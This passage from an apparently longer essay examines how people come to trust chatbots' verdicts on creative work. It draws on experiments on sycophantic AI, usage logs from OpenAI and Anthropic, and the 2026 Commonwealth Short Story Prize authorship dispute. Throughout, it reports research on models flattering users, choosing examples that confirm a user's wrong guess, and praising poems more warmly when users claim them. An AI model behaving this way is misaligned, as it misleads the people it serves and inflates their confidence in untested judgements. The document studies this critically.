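A chatbot can also mislead without praising anyone. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, adapted a classic puzzle in which people try to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but people tend to guess a narrower one, such as numbers that rise by two. If a chatbot then offers 8, 10, 12, people may take it as confirmation of their guess, even though the example fits both rules.

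Batista and Griffiths show that this would mislead even a perfectly rational person who believed the chatbot was choosing examples fairly. Such a person would update by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

The probability of a rule h after an example d is proportional to how probable that rule makes the example, multiplied by how probable the rule seemed before.

Suppose 100 people each think there is an 80% chance that the rule is numbers that rise by two and a 20% chance that it is any even numbers. When the chatbot asks for a guess, 80 of them name the narrow rule and 20 the broad one. The chatbot then gives each person an example that fits their guess. Suppose also that one in ten sets of even numbers rises by two. The 80 who named the narrow rule see a set that rises by two, and their confidence in that rule goes from 80% to about 98%. Of the 20 who named the broad rule, 18 see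 a set that rules out the narrow one, and two see a set that fits both and also become about 98% sure of the narrow rule.

Average belief in the false rule is still 80%, so the group has learned nothing. But 82 of the 100 people are now almost certain that the rule is true. A chatbot that picked even numbers at random would have shown about 90 of the 100 that the rule was false.

The experiment put 557 people through three rounds of the puzzle with GPT-5.1, which had different instructions for different groups.

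| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed even numbers at random | 29.5% |
| Chose examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the user, with no instructions about examples | 11.8% |
| Chose examples that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% |

Confidence rose by 9.5 points out of 100 among people who saw only fitting examples and by 5.4 points among those who used ordinary GPT-5.1. It fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random examples. Most of this group still failed to find the rule, but they were much less sure of their wrong answers. More of them dropped out before giving a final rating (16%, compared with 2% of those who saw fitting examples), but the difference is too small to explain their lead.

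The harm came from the choice of examples, not from praise. People whose chatbot was told to make them feel intelligent found the rule twice as often as people using ordinary GPT-5.1, although with about 100 people in each group, that difference could be chance. For the same reason, a critique in a cool tone can still be unfair. If the son says his poem works because the language is plain, the chatbot can quote four plain lines that succeed and leave out the stanza where the plain language is flat. The quotations would be accurate, but he would become more confident in a view that the chatbot hadn't tested.

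The comparison with poetry is imperfect because the puzzle has a correct answer. Batista and Griffiths also point out that in creative work a model is often right to go along with the user's idea. That is true when the son wants help continuing in the same style, but when he wants a second opinion, a chatbot that only finds support for the first has not given him one.

Agreeable chatbots may also change how people see themselves. Batista and Griffiths describe an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which people had brief conversations with sycophantic models. Afterwards they rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic, more often rated themselves as better than average, and were more certain of their attitudes. How this would affect deference is unclear. A poet with a higher opinion of himself might rely less on a chatbot's verdict, or he might rely on it more, reasoning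 that a critic who recognises his talent must know good poetry.

### How models respond to disagreement

When a user objects to a chatbot's verdict, its reply may make it seem more or less of an expert. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how 14 models replied when a simulated user challenged an answer. There were six kinds of challenge: the user could dispute a fact, the evidence for a claim, the model's competence, its agreement with established knowledge, or its right to give advice, or could object that its advice might do harm. The study classified each of the 32,340 replies by whether the model kept its claim, whom it treated as the authority, how it handled the disagreement socially, and what support it offered.

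The models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet they apologised to, praised or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of replies, and openly pushed back in only 2.3%. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. If the son objects that his middle stanza isn't slack, the model might tell him that he has made an excellent point but still say that the stanza loses momentum.

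An apology is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its verdict. Alnasser and colleagues worry that users will take it as a correction and accept an unchanged answer, but they didn't measure users' reactions. Such replies may also remind users of a secure human expert, who can concede a point graciously while keeping their overall judgement, though this is also untested.

The models usually had good reason to keep their claims on questions of fact, because about 96% of their first answers were correct. Advice, which is closer to criticism of a poem, couldn't be checked this way. The models were 9.4 percentage points more likely than usual to keep a recommendation when the user questioned its evidence, and 6.7 points less likely when the user questioned their right to advise. If poems are similar, a model will tend to keep its criticism more often when a son asks what it is based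 on than when he says that a machine can't judge an elegy. If the son's question exposed a weak argument, a good critic would be more likely to back down in response to it than to the remark about machines.

The models referred the challenger to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies about health and 49% of replies about law. In politics and religion, where there is no obvious professional to consult, the figure was about 14%. Poetry has editors and teachers, but no profession with comparable authority. So a chatbot that often refers people to doctors may seldom suggest that a poet consult an editor, and users may conclude that they don't need one.

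The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while an older, small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. Another language model classified the replies, and it agreed with a human expert only 71% of the time on what had happened to the claim. The difficulty was mostly in judging how far a claim had softened, and two human experts agreed with each other about as often.

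### From manner to deference

These findings suggest how the son could come to rely on a chatbot's taste. None of the experiments used poems, and some of the steps in this explanation are inferences.

The process probably starts with vocabulary. The chatbot writes about enjambment, restraint and an earned ending, and the son assumes that anyone who talks like this has been trained to judge poetry. That assumption is reasonable for people, who usually learn these words while reading and arguing about poems. A model learns them in pretraining and can apply them to a poem it misjudges. In the experiment on explanations, length alone raised people's confidence, which makes this step plausible, but the experiment didn't vary technical language.

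He may also expect the chatbot to be good at judging elegies if it has corrected his spelling and explained a legal letter. Lack and colleagues call it a fallacy of composition when people infer broad competence from success at a narrow task. They point out that human abilities often do go together, which makes the inference natural. Again, they argue for this but do not test it with critics.

Then the chatbot praises the poem, as he hoped it would. This step has better evidence, though it comes from two separate sets of experiments. Sharma and colleagues showed that models give warmer feedback on poems when users say they wrote or like them. Cheng and colleagues showed that people trust an adviser more when it takes their side. Neither study included poets reading praise of their own work, but people who enjoy support in a quarrel probably enjoy it for their writing too.

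Finally, nothing happens later to show that the praise was wrong. People learn how far to trust most machines by using them. Lack and colleagues give the example of a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. If the prediction is always off by 20 minutes, the owner soon stops believing it. A chatbot's verdict on a poem can't be checked against a later result in this way. This argument is based more on the nature of taste than on any experiment.

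Other people's reactions are weaker evidence against the son's impression than they seem. Suppose he sends the poem to a magazine that accepts 5% of good poems and 1% of weak ones. A rejection multiplies the odds that the poem is good by 95/99, so if he thought the chance was 50%, he should now think it is about 49%. He would need a long run of rejections to learn much, and the chatbot can offer a flattering explanation for each one.

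A user who is pleased with a reply will probably ask again. In experiments on personal advice, people said they were about 13% more likely to return to a flattering AI, though the experiments tested only brief encounters and did not measure actual use. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci of Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model.

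### Reasons to expect less deference

Some of the same experiments suggest that people are harder to sway than this account implies. Flattery changed people's views of their own conflicts only about half to two-thirds as much as it changed their views of scenarios they imagined being in. The experiments differed in other ways, but people may have firmer opinions about things they know well, as a poet knows his own poem. The experienced doctors who resisted bad explanations are another reason to expect practised writers to defer less than beginners.

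People also trust machines less on subjective matters. In the experiment that varied the source, participants rated the same advice 0.64 points lower for quality and 1.09 points lower for moral trust when they thought it came from an AI. But the advice changed their opinion of their own conduct about as much whichever source they believed it came from. People with little trust in an adviser may therefore still be influenced by it.

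Users may discount praise they expect, but none of the flattery experiments measured by how much. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on those experiments, told Stanford University that users know models flatter them, but not that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". Users who know that chatbots flatter may also still miss it in a reply that reads like a neutral analysis. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people might come to like flattering models less if the flattery were more visible, just as they lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere, but they leave this for others to test.

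A user who discounts a chatbot's praise should also give more weight to its absence. If a chatbot praises 90% of good poems and 80% of weak ones, a weak poem is twice as likely as a good one to go unpraised, so a reply without praise halves the odds that the poem is good.

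## Observed uses of chatbots as critics and judges

Researchers recruited the participants in these experiments and usually chose what they read. To learn how often people ask a chatbot for its opinion of their work, and what they do with that opinion, we have to look at ordinary use. The companies that run chatbots hold records of this use, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published counts from theirs.

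### Requests for critique

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, chosen at random from ChatGPT's consumer plans from May 2024 to mid-2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic, so no researcher read them. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, a press report on the study, 10.6% of the messages asked ChatGPT to edit or critique a text. At the June 2025 rate of about 2.6 billion messages a day, that share would be nearly 280 million a day.

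Most of those requests probably have little to do with taste. The category includes requests to fix the commas in a letter as well as requests to judge whether an elegy is good, and the text may be someone else's. Only 1.4% of messages were about writing fiction, which suggests that few of the requests involve literary work, although the fiction category apparently counts requests for new fiction and not for opinions of existing work.

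Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and the rest only expressed views or feelings. "Is my middle stanza slack?" would fall in the first group and "Tighten my middle stanza" in the second. Counting only messages that ask for advice about a supplied text would give a better estimate of how many people want a verdict. That count would still miss some deference, because a chatbot has to treat some words as weak to tighten a stanza, and a user who keeps the new version has accepted that judgement without asking for it.

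The sample leaves out users who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. It therefore excludes any poems those teenagers shared, and any conversations that users deleted because the writing they discussed, such as an elegy, was too private.

According to data from Anthropic, about 14% of conversations with Claude in one week of December 2025 concerned the creative arts. That figure presumably includes both requests to write something, such as a limerick for a birthday card, and requests for an opinion on a limerick the user has written.

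### Users who treat Claude as an authority

The Anthropic figure comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether conversations with Claude might weaken people's own judgement. The study covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, about 60% of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A small model first removed conversations where this risk hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest, from "none" to "severe", for three risks: that users would come away with false beliefs, hand over their value judgements to Claude, or hand over actions that ought to express their own values.

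It also rated four conditions that might increase those risks. One is authority projection, which means treating the AI as a source of superior or definitive guidance.

| Level of authority projection | Example of a user's words | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | "you're the expert on this" | about 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | "you know better than me" | about 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | about 1 in 3,900 |

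Oddly, the severe level is more than twice as common as the moderate one, perhaps partly because of the kind of conversation the classifier picked up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues grouped 539 of the flagged conversations by the role the user gave the AI, and the most common was "expert, mentor or adviser". The next largest group consisted of users who made the AI call *them* master, and was included by mistake. Other users called Claude their own master, sometimes in role play.

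Someone who trusts a chatbot's taste is more likely to write something mild, such as "you're the expert on this", than anything stronger, and may write nothing of the kind. The study classed roughly 8,600 conversations as mild, but it describes what users said only at the moderate and severe levels, so it doesn't show how many of the mild ones concerned creative work.

The creative arts were among the safer subjects, with fewer than 1% of conversations carrying a moderate or severe risk of any kind, compared with between 8 and 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The low figure is poor evidence that people rarely defer to Claude about poems, because the scale for value judgements is mostly about right and wrong, with examples such as "tell me if I'm a good person". If a user asked whether a poem was good and believed the answer, the conversation would probably be rated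 "none".

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also distinguish deference from the harm they were looking for, since children reasonably defer to parents and patients to doctors. In a later experiment, when users asked the chatbot to make a value judgement for them, the researchers counted a direct answer as harmful and preferred a reply that referred users back to their own values. That may suit someone deciding whether to leave a marriage, but a critic who answered every question about a stanza that way would not help the poet.

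More than 95% of the classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

A classifier also has no information about the user beyond what he types. The son may read that his last line is "earned", believe it and send the poem to a magazine. The log would contain the poem, the reply and perhaps "thanks", and it would look the same if he had thought the reply was nonsense. It wouldn't include his earlier opinion or any friend he consulted afterwards. His other conversations would be missing too, because the study analysed each conversation separately.

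In the 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement that was not really their own. They counted a case as confirmed only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, so they would have missed users who adopted a chatbot's taste and were content with it.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having adopted Claude's value judgements or acted on its words, often with regret. Regret usually follows a visible consequence, such as a quarrel over a message that Claude wrote, and a wrong opinion of a poem seldom has one. Users who defer to a chatbot about poems would therefore probably give it a thumbs-up, and their deference would be counted as a success.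 OpenAI partly blamed thumbs-up ratings for the flattering update it withdrew in 2025.

### The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In May 2026 a chatbot's answer about one short story made international news. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is for unpublished fiction by writers from across the Commonwealth. According to The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026), a team of readers and then five judges, chaired by the novelist Louise Doughty, cut that year's 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. Farook (2026) wrote in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, on behalf of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, that at least seven people read each winning story.

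The British literary magazine *Granta* published the five stories on 12 May. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a 61-year-old Trinidadian. Kejera (2026) summarises it in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* as the story of a man who lusts after another woman and tries but fails to kill his wife. The regional judge, Sharma Taylor, called the language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative".

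Within days, readers alleged that a machine had written the story. *Commonwealth-winning short story faces allegations of being written by AI*, published by KBC, quotes some of the lines they objected to, including "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, ran the story through Pangram, a commercial program for detecting machine-written text, which classed all of it as AI-generated. Pangram also flagged two of the other four winning stories, one only in part. The foundation replied that the writers had personally stated that they used no AI.

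Nazir denied the allegation. He says a chronic health condition makes it hard to sit at a desk for long, so he dictates almost everything to his phone and then edits it lightly (The Indian Express, *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’*, 2026).

*Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. In a statement, its publisher, Sigrid Rausing (2026), said that the magazine had shown the story to Claude and asked whether it was AI-generated. According to Claude's long reply, the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but two passages, a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land, were too oddly specific to fit the pattern and might be its human core, if it had one. Rausing drew no firm conclusion. She wrote that nobody might ever know, and that a machine's criticism of these writers could reflect its own bias.

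Some of the coverage left out her caution. In *Literary prize winner accused of using AI in award-winning story*, an article for the radio station LBC, Rowe reported that *Granta* had reviewed the story and concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The quoted words were Claude's, but the article attributed them to *Granta*, a magazine famous for its literary judgement. ABP Live's *The Story That May Have Been Written By ChatGPT* (2026) described the result of the same test as inconclusive.

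The foundation spent a month on its own review, interviewing the regional winners and examining drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It used no AI tools, because of concerns about consent and the ownership of unpublished work. On 22 June Farook said the foundation was satisfied that none of the winners had used AI to write their stories. Eight days later Nazir won the overall prize of £5,000. By then *Granta* had ended its arrangement to publish the winners.

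### Who wrote the story and whether it is good

Rausing's statement mentions only one question to Claude, about authorship. The answer has no direct bearing on the story's quality, since people write bad stories and a machine might write a good one. Some of the story's critics did not separate the two questions, citing its similes both as signs of machine writing and as faults.

Claude's answer is weak evidence of authorship, mainly because nobody knows how often such answers are wrong. A language model may be good at recognising machine-written text, although Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) mocks the test as circular. To learn how reliable "almost certainly" was, *Granta* would have had to ask the same question about many stories whose origins it knew. If Claude gave this answer for nine in ten machine-written stories and six in ten lyrical stories by people, the answer would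 multiply the odds of a machine author by only 1.5. The question may also have influenced the reply, because people seldom ask whether a story is AI-generated unless they suspect that it is.

Pangram's result is supported by a better comparison. For an article in The Atlantic, one of the company's researchers ran the program on all 75 regional winners since 2012, and ABP Live reports that it flagged none from before 2025. This suggests that the program doesn't flag literary prose indiscriminately. But the 65 older stories can't show how it treats a text that a Trinidadian writer dictated to his phone, and Kejera objects that detectors are unreliable and biased against people whose English is not "standard". The foundation's evidence included drafts and time stamps, which record how a story was written, but its statement describes them only in general terms.

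If *Granta* had asked Claude whether the story was good, the answer would have been weak evidence too. OpenAI's models overrated dense, literary-sounding nonsense in Heilig's experiments, and Claude may share the weakness. If the allegation were true, self-preference could also have raised Claude's rating. Mentioning the prize or the suspicions might have raised or lowered it. Claude could not have relied on the story's reputation, as it might with Kafka, because the story was new.

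The most useful part of Claude's reply was its remark about the two passages. Anyone can read the paragraph about the acre and judge whether its writing is more alive than the rest, regardless of who wrote it.

### What the case suggests about expert readers

Experienced readers of fiction chose this story, so the case bears on human taste as well as on machines. If the foundation is right, many readers were confident that AI had written a story that was actually by a man. Some of them probably liked it less as a result, as people did when researchers told them that AI had made a piece of music. If the allegation were true, expert judges would have preferred an AI-written story to thousands by people. That would be embarrassing for a prize meant to discover writers, but it would not necessarily mean that the judges were wrong about the story's merit.

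On either account, people disagreed sharply about the same sentences. Taylor praised the economy of imagery that other readers found senseless. Doughty continued to defend the story after the review, calling it "poetic and deeply moving" (Repeating Islands, *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review*, 2026). By then she had a decision to defend, and many of the critics had heard the accusation before reading the story. The judges' original praise is better evidence of how the story strikes an experienced reader, because they wrote it before the public accusations.

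Kejera discusses the charge that the prize rewards a postcolonial formula. If it did, a writer who had studied past winners and a model trained on similar fiction might both write in the same style, and the judges could not tell from style alone whether the writer or the model had written a story.

Machine-made work has won other contests, though some of those wins mean little. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists a science-fiction story that Shen Yang generated in 66 rounds of prompting for a contest in Jiangsu, China. The organiser hid the experiment from the judges. The story shared second prize with 17 others, and 90 of about 200 entries won an award. A Japanese web novel made mostly with AI is a stronger example, because both judges and readers chose it. It won the grand prize and the readers' award in a 2025 contest run by the publisher AlphaPolis.

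### Institutions and their rules

Institutions that have consulted software about creative work have often done so to find out who wrote it. In 2024 the organisers of a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled their list of eight winners because they had concluded that three of the winning poems were AI-generated. Yu notes that they relied partly on two commercial tools, Scribbr and QuillBot.

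In March 2026 The New York Times cut ties with a freelance journalist who admitted using AI to write a book review, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. It is unclear how much of the judgement came from the AI, and readers of the review could not have known either, since a reviewer can form an opinion of a book and use a chatbot only for the prose.

The rules that followed these disputes mostly concern entrants. AlphaPolis changed its contest rules and cancelled the novel's print edition. The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar allegation about its winner in October 2026. It had an independent investigator analyse the author's drafts, found no evidence of generative AI and let the award stand. For 2027 it is introducing AI declarations for submitted stories and shortlisted writers, and guidance for judges on assessing and raising concerns about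 AI use. The Commonwealth Foundation has begun talks with other organisations about when literary prizes should use AI checkers.

A judge who privately asks a chatbot which of two finalists is better raises a different problem, because an author's declaration wouldn't reveal it. The foundation's reason for avoiding AI tools would still apply. An author who hasn't agreed to have an unpublished story uploaded has the same complaint whether the judge asks the chatbot who wrote it or how good it is.

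### What logs and cases add to the experiments

An experiment can show that flattery or a long explanation causes people to trust a reply, but the researcher chooses what is asked and when. Logs record what people ask of their own accord. When users handed value judgements to Claude, they had nearly always requested the verdict, and they rarely argued with it. The Commonwealth case also shows how a verdict can spread, which experiments on individual readers would miss. Claude's answer to one publisher reached thousands of people who had not asked the question, and some of them received it without its caveats and under *Granta*'s name.

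Press reports and usage logs are both skewed samples. Press reports can't show how common the practice is, because an editor who consults a chatbot and is satisfied with the answer doesn't make the news. *Granta*'s question was reported because a scandal had already begun. The logs cover consumer accounts on two services, and the companies that sell those services did much of the analysis. The thumbs-up ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and Anthropic warns that such ratings may over-represent both very good and very bad conversations.

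Anthropic suggests interviewing users and following them across several conversations. For poems, researchers could run the before-and-after rating test outside the laboratory by asking volunteers to score their own drafts before they open a chatbot and again a week later.
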